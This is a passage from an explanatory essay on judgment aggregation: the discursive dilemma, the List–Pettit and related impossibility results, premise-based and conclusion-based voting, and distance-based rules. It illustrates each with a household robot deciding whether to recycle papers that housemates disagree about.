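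Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt. List and Pettit themselves call it demanding, and Mongin argues that it has no moral or democratic appeal and is only technically convenient. Systematicity requires a group to treat "the papers are finished with" and "the papers end in the recycling bin" in the same way, although the first is a reason for the second.

Independence, the requirement that the group settle each proposition separately, is easier to defend. Mongin (2018) explains in *Judgment Aggregation* that it prevents whoever draws up the list of questions from changing the answer to one by adding or removing others. For a household robot, that person could be the designer who chooses its fluents.

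### When only a dictator is left

Groups often give some members more weight than others, which violates anonymity, but relaxing that condition barely helps. Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that no method can meet the other conditions and also avoid having a dictator, which is a much weaker requirement than anonymity. A dictator is one person whose answers the group always adopts, whatever anyone else thinks. For example, giving Ana two votes and the others one each satisfies systematicity and makes no one a dictator, so it must sometimes produce incomplete or inconsistent answers.

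Dietrich and List (2007) worked out which lists of propositions cause this trouble. Their result relies on minimally inconsistent sets, which are sets of propositions that contradict each other as a whole but become consistent if we remove any one of them. An example is *p*, *q* and "not *r*". According to their theorem, as List summarizes it, systematic methods reduce to following one person, or always adopting the opposite of one person's answers, if and only if the list has two features:

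- It contains a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members.
- In some minimally inconsistent set, reversing an even number of members removes the contradiction.

The housemates' list has both. If we reverse *p* and *q* in the set above, we get "not *p*, not *q*, not *r*", which is consistent.

If no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members, an odd-sized group can safely use majority voting. A robot could therefore use it for unrelated facts, such as whether a pail belongs on the shelf and whether some gloves belong in the drawer. Majority voting would also work for a cart that has to be on one of two wards, since a majority against one ward is a majority for the other. For longer lists, it may be hard to tell whether majority voting is safe. Endriss reports that checking this belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP.

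Dokow and Holzman (2010) dropped the requirement to treat all propositions alike. They kept independence and added the requirement that the group accept any proposition everyone accepts. Dictatorship is still the only possibility if the list has the reversal feature and is path-connected. A list is path-connected if we can get from any proposition to any other by steps in which accepting one proposition, along with others on the list, forces us to accept the next.

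The nurses' list is path-connected. If the cart is on ward A, it isn't on ward B. If it isn't on B, and isn't on A either, it must be on C. Similar steps connect every answer to every other. The list also has the reversal feature, because "on A" and "on B" contradict each other, but "not on A" and "not on B" don't, since the cart could be on C. So if a robot decides ward by ward, accepts any answer the nurses all agree on, and always concludes that the cart is on exactly one ward, the same nurse must be getting her way every time.

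The housemates are in a better position if they all take for granted the rule that links *r* to *p* and *q*. A no to *p* then forces a no to *r*, but no chain of steps that starts from a no reaches a yes. Their list is therefore not path-connected, and the robot can answer no to each proposition by default unless everyone says yes. This gives no to *p*, *q* and *r*, so the papers stay on the table. This default is a special case of a construction in Endriss's proof of the Dokow–Holzman theorem. It treats the housemates equally and always gives an answer. It also never produces a contradiction, because everyone accepts *r* exactly when everyone accepts both *p* and *q*.

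The default lets any one housemate keep the papers out of the bin. This may be reasonable when a robot is about to throw away somebody's belongings, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to put out a fire. The outcome also depends on how the designer words the questions. Suppose the designer replaces *p* with "somebody still needs the papers" and keeps "no" as the default. If only Chloe says the papers are needed, and everyone agrees that the instruction covers them, the contradiction returns, because the group concludes that nobody needs the papers and that the instruction covers them, but also that they should stay out of the bin.

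The default can also fail if people may question the linking rule itself. Mongin shows that the court's list is path-connected once it includes the legal rule as a proposition. If a group wants to settle such a list one proposition at a time and respect unanimity, it must again have a dictator.

### Restricting the disagreement

Majority voting gives consistent answers on any list of propositions if people's disagreements follow a pattern called unidimensional alignment, as List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. A group has this pattern if its members can stand in a line so that, on each proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's answers match that person's and are consistent because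 that person's are.

Ana, Ben and Chloe can't form such a line. Chloe disagrees with the other two on *p*, Ben on *q* and Ana on *r*. Anyone who disagrees with the other two on a proposition has to be at an end of the line, so three people would have to share two ends.

If Chloe also said no to *q*, the three could line up as Ana, Ben, Chloe, with those who say yes to each proposition on one side and those who say no on the other. The group would adopt Ben's answers, that the papers are finished with but the instruction doesn't cover them, so the papers would stay where they are. The vote would work even though Chloe would now disagree with Ana about all three propositions instead of two, so people don't have to agree more, as long as they can line up this way.

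An agent usually can't choose whose instructions it receives, so it can't guarantee this pattern. It can check whether a given set of majority answers is consistent and act on them if they are, but it needs another rule for when they aren't. List and Pettit mention that discussion might bring people's views into line, but they also refer to work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how groups become polarized.

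### Leaving questions open

A group can also avoid contradictions by answering fewer questions. If it accepts only what all its members accept, its answers are always consistent. But Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about each of *p*, *q* and *r*, so they would have no collective view about the papers. List and Pettit say most groups that worked this way would be in "a state of suspended animation".

When the robot finishes, the papers are either in the bin or not, even if the group has left a question undecided. If the robot does nothing, it brings about the outcome Ben and Chloe predicted. When the group leaves a question open, the outcome therefore depends on something else, such as the robot's default behavior or the choices of whoever wrote its software.

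Asking for a little more than consistency doesn't help much either. If the group may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from the answers it has given, List reports that the only methods that meet the other conditions of the later theorems are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what all members of a fixed set of people accept. An oligarchy of one person is a dictatorship, and an oligarchy that includes everybody brings the group back to unanimity.

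### Requiring a supermajority

A less drastic option is to accept a proposition only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group supports it, where *k* is the number of propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set on the list. This prevents contradictions. For the housemates, *k* is 3, so more than two thirds of them must support a proposition.

To see why, suppose that more than two thirds of a group accept *p*, more than two thirds accept *q* and more than two thirds accept "not *r*". Fewer than a third then reject each one. Even if nobody rejects more than one, the people who reject any of them don't make up the whole group, so at least one person must accept all three. That person would contradict themselves, and we have assumed that nobody does.

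Endriss calculates that in a group of 30, a threshold of 21 people is enough but 20 is not. In a group of three, two people are exactly two thirds, so all three must agree, and the housemates again decide nothing. The threshold rises with the number of connected facts. If the cart could be on any of ten wards, the ten denials would form a minimally inconsistent set, and more than nine tenths of the nurses would have to support each answer.

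Larger groups can reach decisions this way but may fail to draw the obvious conclusion from them. For example, four of ten housemates might accept both *p* and *q*, while three accept only *p* and three accept only *q*. *p* and *q* each have seven supporters, so both pass. Only four people support *r* and six oppose it, so the group takes no view on whether the papers go in the bin, even though it has accepted everything needed to decide.

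List and Pettit allow the group to add whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted. The group would then add *r*, and its propositions would still be consistent. But the robot would bin the papers with the support of four of the ten people, and the group would no longer be treating every proposition the same way.

### Giving up separate votes

List thinks the most convincing solution is to give up independence, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others. A group can vote on the reasons and derive the outcome from them (the premise-based procedure), or it can choose the consistent set of answers closest to everyone's judgments (a distance-based rule). These methods can always give an agent instructions it can carry out, if they include a way to break ties.

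The price is that somebody has to decide how the questions depend on each other. List describes a general method, the sequential priority procedure, in which the group takes the questions in a fixed order. It follows the majority on each question unless earlier answers have already settled it. For the papers, the order makes all the difference:

| Order of the questions | *p* | *q* | *r* | Result |
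|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, then *q*, then *r* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ana's answers |
| *p*, then *r*, then *q* | Yes | No | No | Ben's answers |
| *q*, then *r*, then *p* | No | Yes | No | Chloe's answers |

In the second row, the majority accepts *p* and rejects *r*. The only answer to *q* consistent with those two is no, so the group must say no even though Ana and Chloe both say yes. Whoever sets the order can make the robot adopt any housemate's answers without changing any votes.

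## Voting on the reasons or on the outcome

The order of the questions is easier to defend if it follows a principle. The housemates could settle the reasons first, because the outcome should follow from them. Or they could vote only on where the papers go, because that is all the robot has to decide. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* defines a procedure for each approach. A premise is a proposition that serves as a reason, and the conclusion is the proposition that depends on the premises.

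- Premise-based procedure: the group takes a majority vote on each premise, then derives the conclusion from the results.
- Conclusion-based procedure: the group takes a majority vote on the conclusion and makes no collective judgment on the premises.

The premises are *p* (the papers are finished with) and *q* (the instruction covers them), and the conclusion is *r* (they end up in the recycling bin). Under the premise-based procedure, *p* and *q* each pass by two votes to one, so the robot bins the papers and surprises Ben and Chloe. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Ben and Chloe outvote Ana on *r*, so the papers stay on the table and only Ana is surprised.

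If the conclusion is the only fluent in dispute, conclusion-based voting always surprises as few people as possible, because the majority gets the outcome it predicted. A robot that only had to keep the total divergence low would then never need to ask about reasons. Asking could still be worthwhile, because a robot may also have to justify what it does and the majority's prediction may be wrong.

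With three people and two premises, the procedures disagree only if one person accepts both premises, another accepts only *p* and the third accepts only *q*. This happens in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 percent. According to List, the share approaches 25 percent as the group grows.

### An outcome nobody expected

When a majority accepts each of two premises, at least one person must have expected the premise-based outcome. Any two majorities of the same group share a member, and that member accepts both premises.

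A third premise removes this guarantee. Pettit's workers, for example, would give up a pay rise that all three wanted to keep. *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation* (Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre) describes a similar case by the economist Klaus Nehring, in which a court orders a defendant to pay damages although none of its three judges thinks he owes them.

The same thing can happen in the flat. Suppose binning the papers also requires that they contain nothing private (*s*), and Ana has noticed a bank statement in the pile.

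| | *p*: finished with | *q*: instruction covers papers | *s*: nothing private | *r*: papers in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premise-based result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot bins the papers, which gives everyone a divergence of 1, whereas leaving them on the table would have given everyone a divergence of 0.

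Requiring a larger majority on each premise helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. If eleven people each reject a different one of eleven premises, every premise passes by ten votes to one, even though nobody accepts the conclusion that depends on all of them.

### The case for voting on reasons

Pettit defends premise-based voting as part of a theory of democracy. He holds that citizens should be able to contest what their government does, which they can do effectively only if they know its reasons. According to Bovens and Rabinowicz in *Democracy and Argument*, his argument is that a vote on the premises makes those reasons public, while a vote on the conclusion hides them. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, connects this to the republican tradition, which holds that people are free only if the state cannot interfere arbitrarily in their lives, and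 that being able to contest its actions helps prevent such interference.

List concludes from this way of thinking that a group should be able to justify its actions, and that its judgments should fit together across different questions and over time. People already expect both of individuals, and List extends the expectation to groups.

A robot that follows the premise-based procedure can tell Chloe that it binned the papers because the housemates decided, two to one, that nobody needed them. She can show the others the form she still has to send off. If the housemates had voted only on the outcome, the robot could just tell Ana that two people expected the papers to stay, so she wouldn't know whether to argue about the papers or about the instruction. The robot would also have learned nothing it could apply to next week's flyers.

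Pettit's argument is about states, which can coerce people, so it is weaker when only a pile of paper is at stake. It matters more if the robot can restrict what somebody does, for example by locking a medicine cabinet.

Conclusion-based voting can also supply reasons, if the group works them out afterwards. In the procedure that Pigozzi and colleagues propose, the group first votes on the conclusion. It then looks for the set of answers to the premises that supports this result and differs least from what its members said. With the original two premises, the housemates reject *r*, and there are three ways to justify that:

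- *p* is true and *q* is false. This differs from the housemates' answers in 3 places.
- *p* is false and *q* is true. This also differs in 3 places.
- Both are false. This differs in 4 places.

The first two tie, so the robot can report that one of the reasons for binning the papers fails, but not which one. Even without a tie, these reasons would have played no part in the decision, so the outcome of the vote would be the same if Chloe showed that one of them was false.

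### The case for voting on outcomes

People have to live with outcomes, and they can often agree on one without agreeing on why. List's example is a legislature that wants to protect a natural habitat. Some members value its beauty, others its rare species or its religious importance. All of them support protection, but a majority rejects each proposed reason. If the legislature insisted on settling the reason first, it would fail to protect the habitat even though every member wants to. It might also offend people, since an atheist who would happily vote for protection may object to declaring that the habitat honors God's creation.

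List calls such decisions "incompletely theorized" agreements, a term borrowed from Cass Sunstein. These agreements also protect privacy. If Chloe needs the papers because they include a letter about a medical test, she may be willing to say that the papers should stay but not why.

Agreement of this kind is sometimes weaker than it looks. The legislators could all accept each other's reasons and still want the park, since a place can be both beautiful and full of rare species. But Ben and Chloe's reasons conflict, because each accepts the premise the other rejects. If each persuaded the other to accept that premise, both would expect the papers to go in the bin.

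Mongin calls unanimous agreement for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity", and argues that a group need not respect it as it would real agreement. The three-premise case fits this description. All three housemates expect the papers to stay, but each for a reason that the other two reject.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a shared prediction as proof that the outcome is right, but it is a weaker argument for letting the robot ignore the prediction. If Ben and Chloe both expect the robot to leave papers alone, they will leave theirs on the table, and if the robot then removes them, Ben and Chloe will lose them even if their reasons conflict. Spurious agreement can also be correct. In the three-premise case, the papers should stay if even one of the three objections is sound.

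### Combining the two approaches

A group might want to vote on each premise separately but never override an outcome that everyone expects. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, studied rules under which a group decides each premise independently of the others and respects unanimous agreement on every proposition. They showed that whether such a rule can avoid a dictator or an oligarchy depends on how the premises are connected with one another and with the other propositions.

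The housemates can manage it in the three-premise case by rejecting any premise they don't all support. The same default lets any one of them keep the papers out of the bin.

A second conclusion can make the combination impossible. Suppose the robot should also straighten the pile if at least one of the three premises holds. If Ana accepts only *p*, Ben only *q* and Chloe only *s*, everyone expects a neat pile. But no premise has all three votes, so the group rejects all of them and the robot leaves the pile as it is. Respecting everyone's expectation here would mean letting a premise pass with one vote, but the rule about the bin requires three, so no voting threshold works for both. The only method that meets all the requirements is to adopt one housemate's answers to all three premises.

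### Which procedure is right more often

If *r* has a correct answer, it also matters how often each procedure reaches it. Bovens and Rabinowicz address this with Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Take three people who are each right about each premise with a probability of 0.7, independently of one another and of their other answers. The probability that a majority is right about one premise is

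0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If *r* is true, both premises are true. The premise-based procedure then gives the right answer only if a majority is right about each premise, which has a probability of 0.784², or 0.61. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a person votes for *r* only if they accept both premises, which has a probability of 0.7², or 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three do so is also about 0.49.

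If exactly one premise is false, the premise-based procedure fails only if majorities accept both premises, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216, or 0.17. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each person wrongly accepts *r* with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and a majority does so with probability 0.11. The same method gives the figures for two false premises.

| Probability of the right answer on *r* | Both premises true | Exactly one false | Both false |
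|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conclusion-based procedure | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Premise-based voting is right more often than conclusion-based voting when the papers should go, but less often when they should stay. Which procedure is right more often overall depends on how common each case is. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, both procedures are right about 81 percent of the time. If each is true 70 percent of the time, premise-based voting is right 74 percent of the time and conclusion-based voting 70 percent. If each is true 30 percent of the time, conclusion-based voting is right 89 percent of the time and premise-based voting 87 percent.

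These figures fit the general pattern Bovens and Rabinowicz found. Premise-based voting is usually more accurate, but conclusion-based voting tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very reliable and the premises are seldom true. This is partly because two mistakes can cancel out. If the papers are finished with but the instruction doesn't cover them, someone who gets both points wrong still correctly expects them to stay.

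Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often a group reaches the right answer for the right reasons, and premise-based voting always does better by this measure. In the example, the probability that a majority is right about each premise is 0.61, whatever the facts are, while the probability that a majority consists of people who are each right about both premises is only 0.49. This matters for a robot that will use the answers again, because a wrong answer to *p* that did no harm today could lead it to throw out the wrong thing next week.

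### Larger groups and harder premises

Premise-based voting gains a great deal from more voters. With people who are right 70 percent of the time and a true *r*, the two procedures compare as follows:

| Number of people | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 101 | Above 0.99 | 0.42 |

Conclusion-based voting gets worse as the group grows because each person is slightly more likely than not to reject *r* when it is true, so a larger group is more likely to reject it by majority. When reliability is above about 0.707, the square root of one half, each person is more likely than not to accept a true *r*, and both procedures improve as the group grows.

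List describes the opposite situation, in which people judge the whole better than its parts. A panel has to decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which it is only if every component works. If there is a fault, each expert may be good at noticing that something is wrong but bad at identifying the faulty part. Suppose each has a 60 percent chance of suspecting a fault, but the suspicions are spread evenly over three components. Most of a large panel will then almost certainly say that the shuttle is unsafe. But only about a fifth of the experts will blame each component, so a panel that votes on the components will declare all of them sound. A robot that asked a family whether it was safe to leave a grandparent alone could have the same problem if everyone sensed that something was wrong but suspected different causes.

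These calculations assume that people report what they believe. De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, studied voters who share a goal and choose their votes to help the group reach it. They found that voting on the premises can always do at least as well as voting on the outcome, because those who would have voted yes on the outcome can accept every premise, and those who would have voted no can reject every premise. In large groups, though, the advantage is almost always marginal. Much of the weakness of voting on the outcome therefore disappears if people know about it and adjust their votes, but three housemates answering a robot's question probably won't. People with different goals may also misreport their views.

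### What the actual answers reveal

The probabilities above describe the procedures before anybody has voted, but by the time the robot has to choose a procedure, it knows how the housemates answered.

Assume again that each housemate is right 70 percent of the time and that each premise was as likely to be true as false before they answered. One yes and one no cancel out, so a two-to-one vote is as informative as a single vote. *p* and *q* therefore each have a 70 percent chance of being true. The chance that both are true, and that the papers should go in the bin, is 49 percent.

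If the robot had asked only about *r* and heard one yes and two noes, it would have estimated the chance at 27 percent. The difference shows how much Ben and Chloe's agreement misleads the robot when it doesn't know their reasons.

Still, 49 percent is close to even, so the evidence hardly favors either procedure. If the housemates were right 80 percent of the time, the chance that the papers should go would be 64 percent, and the premise-based result would be the better guess. With three premises and a reliability of 70 percent, the chance falls to 34 percent, so the unanimous prediction that the papers will stay is probably correct, even though it is spurious.

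### When the outcome cannot be undone

When the evidence is this balanced, the choice should depend on which mistake is worse. Leaving the papers on the table is safer, because they can still be thrown out tomorrow but can't be recovered once they've gone to the recycling plant.

If a conclusion requires every premise to be true, a group that accepts it under the conclusion-based procedure will also accept it under the premise-based one, because the majority that accepts the conclusion must also accept each premise. Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, proved that this holds in general only for questions of that form. If any one premise is enough, the reverse holds, so premise-based voting is stricter.

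Since binning the papers requires both *p* and *q*, the conclusion-based procedure is more cautious. It reduces the chance of wrongly binning them from 17 to 11 percent when exactly one premise is false, but raises the chance of wrongly keeping them from 39 to 51 percent when both are true.

List applies the same reasoning to two imaginary courts. In one, three judges all think the defendant should go to prison, but each thinks he committed a different crime. List would have the judges vote on each crime, so the defendant goes free. In the other, three judges all think a trial was unfair, but each sees a different flaw. Here List leans toward a vote on the outcome, so the defendant gets a new trial. The votes follow the same pattern in both courts, and in each case List picks the procedure that protects the defendant from the worse mistake.

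A robot should therefore not use conclusion-based voting for every irreversible act. Suppose the robot should shut off the water if a pipe is leaking and nobody needs the supply. Because both premises are required, premise-based voting makes the robot more likely to act. The household needs this because doing nothing could ruin the floor, while an unnecessary shutoff is easy to reverse.

Even the more cautious procedure may not be cautious enough. If losing a needed paper is ten times as bad as leaving a useless one on the table, the robot should bin the pile only if it is more than 91 percent sure. If all three housemates accepted both premises, the chance that they were right would still be only 86 percent, so the robot should look through the pile before binning it, or move it somewhere safe.

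### Who decides what counts as a premise

Both procedures require someone to sort the questions into premises and conclusions. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (Im)possibility theorems*, shows how much power this gives to whoever writes the questions. Suppose a cabinet has to decide whether to spend more on education. A majority thinks the country can afford a deficit, and a majority thinks that if it can, spending should rise, but a majority also opposes raising it. A minister who wants the increase can get it by putting only the first two questions to a vote, since the answers imply it, while an opponent can defeat it by asking about the spending directly.

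The designer of a household robot has the same power, since the robot throws out the papers if it asks about *p* and *q* but keeps them if it asks only about the bin.

Premises can also rest on further premises, and Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that premise-based voting can give different results depending on how far back the group goes. Suppose Ana thinks the instruction covers papers because the housemates once agreed to keep the table completely bare. Chloe has forgotten that agreement but thinks "clear" normally includes papers. Ben accepts neither reason, and everyone agrees that either would be enough. If the housemates vote on *q* itself, it passes by two votes to one. If they vote on the reasons for *q*, both fail by two votes to one, so *q* fails and the papers stay. The procedure doesn't settle which level of reasons to vote on, so anyone who wants to use it must specify one.

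List thinks different decisions call for different sets of questions. He suggests that a group should always decide on practical actions, and should also decide on the reasons if its members can reach some shared view of them despite their different outlooks. The group may do better to leave out reasons that divide people too deeply. A household, for example, would ask whether anyone needs the papers but not whether tidiness is a virtue.

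### Voting on facts

Whether people are done with the papers is a question of fact, and a vote doesn't change the answer. List says that a group should probably take a position on a factual premise that is easy to resolve, but voting is only one way to reach that position. Voting works well when everyone has similar evidence and judges it independently.

The housemates may not meet this condition. If the papers are Chloe's, she knows much better than the others whether she still needs them. Suppose she is right 95 percent of the time, while Ana and Ben are guessing and are right 60 percent of the time. If *p* was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, then given their answers, there is only an 11 percent chance that the papers are no longer needed, even though *p* won the vote two to one. If the robot settled *p* by checking, only *q* would remain in dispute, and the two procedures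 would give the same result.

The meaning of the instruction is a better subject for a vote. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that in some decisions there is no independent truth to find, and the right answer is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. A vote can settle what the robot will take "clear the table" to mean in future, though it can't change what Ben meant by it this evening.

### Which procedure people prefer

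In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon tested whether people have a settled preference between the two procedures. He had 1,092 people read about seven company administrators deciding whether an employee fitted a job for someone young and trilingual. Four of the seven thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. The participants saw both procedures side by side and rated which one they agreed with more.

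Between 35 and 52 percent of participants preferred voting on the separate criteria, depending on the story. Support was higher when everybody wanted the job than when nobody did. It was also higher when the criteria seldom occur together, as with youth and long management experience. On average, participants found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who found it simpler were more likely to prefer it.

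*Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009) showed that the same person may switch procedures when the wording changes. Bonnefon gave 260 people a similar table of answers about whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated". Sixty-one percent followed the separate votes and concluded that the employee was both. Later in the session, they saw an identical table with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated", and only 45 percent followed the separate votes. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed, although Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

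In *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, Bonnefon (2011) suggests that people choose whichever procedure is less likely to produce the mistake they fear most. Participants seemed to worry more about withholding deserved praise than about giving undeserved praise, and more about giving undeserved criticism than about withholding deserved criticism. This resembles the advice to use the stricter procedure for irreversible acts, though Bonnefon doesn't know whether people reason this way deliberately. While preparing the materials, he found that many people couldn't apply premise-based voting correctly even when told to.

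If the same holds in homes, the procedure that owners choose for a robot could depend on whether it asks if the papers should go or if they should stay. Participants in these studies also judged other people's votes and had no stake in the result. Bonnefon cites experiments by Tatsuya Kameda on mock juries, which are closer to a group that must accept its own decision. The groups discussed a case either point by point or as a whole. Members who disagreed with the final decision were more satisfied with it if their group had gone point by point. Ben and Chloe might therefore mind losing the papers less if they had first talked through *p* and *q* with Ana.

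## Choosing the end state with the smallest combined gap

Premise-based and conclusion-based voting both require somebody to sort the questions into reasons and outcomes. A robot can avoid this by comparing whole end states. For each end state it can reach, it measures the gap between that state and what each person expects, combines the gaps into one score, and chooses the state with the lowest score.

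The individual gaps can be the divergences that Sikes and colleagues define for one person. Combining them across people is an extension of their measure and not part of it. Sikes and colleagues do suggest taking the maximum, minimum or average of their bounds, but only across several tasks. If *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ are the end states that *n* people expect, person *i*'s gap for an end state *s* is

*d*ᵢ(*s*) = the number of fluents in *s* Δ *e*ᵢ

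### Sum, maximum and leximax

Suppose a robot prepares a meeting room for five colleagues. Four of them expect a film, with the chairs in rows, the blinds closed, the screen down and the lights dimmed (end state A). The fifth expects a discussion, with all four conditions reversed (end state B). The robot could also stop halfway, with the chairs in rows and the blinds closed but the screen up and the lights bright (end state C). A and B differ in four fluents, and C differs from each of them in two.

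| | Gap for each of the four | Gap for the fifth | Sum of gaps | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: film | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: discussion | 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| C: halfway | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

A has the lowest sum because four people have no gap and only one has a complete mismatch. Its sum is lower than C's as soon as two people expect the film. C has the lowest maximum, which depends only on the person with the largest gap, so C would still have the lowest maximum if a thousand people expected the film and one expected the discussion. The total gap would then be 2,002 with C and 4 with A.

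If C is out of reach, A and B tie on the maximum, at 4, even though A suits four people and B suits one. The leximax comparison breaks the tie by sorting each end state's gaps from largest to smallest and comparing the lists entry by entry. A's list is 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 and B's is 4, 4, 4, 4, 0. They first differ in the second entry, where A's is lower, so A wins. If C is available, it beats both because its list starts with 2.

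Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, mention rules in between, which raise each gap to a power before adding. The choice of power adjusts how strongly the rule favors consensus. With squares, A scores 16 and C scores 20, so the film still wins. With cubes, A scores 64 and C scores 40, so the robot stops halfway.

### When a compromise suits nobody

The halfway room treats everyone equally, but it is no good for a film or a discussion. Counting fluents one at a time doesn't capture this, because the four arrangements are useful only together. Konieczny and Pino Pérez raise a similar problem with doctors who each propose a different treatment for the same patient, where choosing one treatment is clearly better than blending them. They describe rules that select only from the states somebody has proposed, if the constraints allow any of those. In the meeting room, such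 a rule would exclude C, and both the sum and leximax would then choose A.

A compromise works better when each part has some value on its own. In *Egalitarian judgment aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2023) imagine a student union buying paintings for its office. Most members love pop art, but if the president buys only that, a few others will detest the office. A mixed selection could prevent this, since people can enjoy one painting without liking the others.

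Botan and colleagues also study a rule that makes the gaps as equal as possible by minimizing the difference between the largest and the smallest. This can leave people worse off for the sake of equality. Suppose only Ana and Chloe lived in the flat. On *p* (the papers are finished with), *q* (the instruction covers them) and *r* (they end up in the recycling bin), Ana answers yes, yes, yes and Chloe answers no, yes, no. If the robot adopted either housemate's answers, her gap would be 0 and the other's would be 2. The equality rule instead picks yes, no, no, which gives both of them a gap of 2, so one is worse off and neither is better off.

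### The agent's share of the gap

Whatever the robot does with the screen, it surprises either one colleague or four. To judge the robot fairly, we need to know how much of the total gap was unavoidable.

Take any two people, *i* and *j*. On each fluent where their expectations differ, every end state must contradict one of them. Their two gaps therefore add up to at least the number of fluents on which they differ, which is a case of what mathematicians call the triangle inequality:

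*d*ᵢ(*s*) + *d*ⱼ(*s*) ≥ difference between *i* and *j*

Now add this up over all pairs of people. Each person belongs to *n* − 1 pairs, so each gap appears *n* − 1 times on the left. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives

total gap ≥ (sum of all pairwise differences) / (*n* − 1)

In the meeting room, four of the ten pairs disagree, by four fluents each. The differences add up to 16, which divided by 4 gives 4. The total gap for the film is also 4, so the fifth colleague's surprise comes entirely from the disagreement.

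Suppose the screen then jams in the up position. The robot's best option is to arrange everything else for the film, which leaves four people with a gap of 1 and the fifth with a gap of 3, for a total of 7. Disagreement accounts for 4 of that total and the jammed screen for 3. If the robot also fails to dim the lights, the total rises to 10. The robot is responsible only for the 3 points above the best reachable total.

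The pairwise bound can be too low when a group splits evenly. If ten people divide five against five over one fluent, 25 pairs disagree and the bound is 25/9, or about 2.8, yet every end state surprises five people. Counting the people in the minority on each fluent and adding up the results is more accurate. The pairwise bound is still useful when the agent knows only how far apart people's expectations are.

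It would also be unfair to judge the robot by a rule its owners didn't choose. If they want the largest gap to be as small as possible, the halfway room is the right choice, but judging the robot by the sum would count 6 avoidable surprises against it. The largest gap can't be smaller than half the largest difference between any two people. In the meeting room that limit is 2, which the halfway room achieves.

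### Counting the reasons, the outcome or both

The same calculation works for the three housemates if consistent answers take the place of reachable end states.

| Answers to *p*, *q* and *r* | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Chloe's gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no (majority answers, inconsistent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes, yes, yes (Ana's answers) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no (Ben's answers) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
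| No, yes, no (Chloe's answers) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each pair of housemates differs on two answers, so the combined gap is at least 6/2, or 3. Only the majority answers achieve this minimum, and they are inconsistent. The rule that connects *r* to *p* and *q* raises the smallest possible total to 4, and a robot that rejected all three propositions would have a total of 5.

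The three best consistent sets of answers tie with a combined gap of 4. Each has gaps of 2, 2 and 0, so the maximum and leximax don't break the tie. But the papers end up in the bin under Ana's answers and stay on the table under Ben's and Chloe's.

The tie disappears if the robot counts only *r*, or only *p* and *q*. With only *r*, keeping the papers has a combined gap of 1 and recycling them has a gap of 2, so the robot keeps them, as it would under conclusion-based voting. With only *p* and *q*, accepting both has a gap of 2 and every alternative has a gap of at least 3, so the robot recycles the papers, as it would under premise-based voting.

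If a mistake about *r* counts *w* times as much as a mistake about *p* or *q*, the combined gap is 2 + 2*w* for Ana's answers and 3 + *w* for Ben's or Chloe's. The papers therefore go if *w* is less than 1 and stay if it is more than 1. A designer who gives the outcome a second fluent, such as "the papers are on the table", has in effect set *w* to 2, perhaps without noticing.

Under the strict definition of divergence, only *r* should count, because the robot can move the papers, but nothing it does this evening changes whether they are finished with or what the instruction meant. The reasons for also counting *p* and *q* are the same as the reasons for voting on them.

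Leaving out a fluent can decide the result too. Suppose four nurses each expect a supply cart on a different one of four wards. If the robot has a fluent for each ward, every location has a total gap of 6. Now suppose its designer omits the fluent for ward D, since the cart must be there if it isn't on A, B or C. Ward D then has a total gap of 3 and every other ward has a total gap of 5, so the robot leaves the cart where the ward D nurse expects it. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) uses the example adapted here to show that even a redundant question can affect what a group decides.

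### The closest consistent answers

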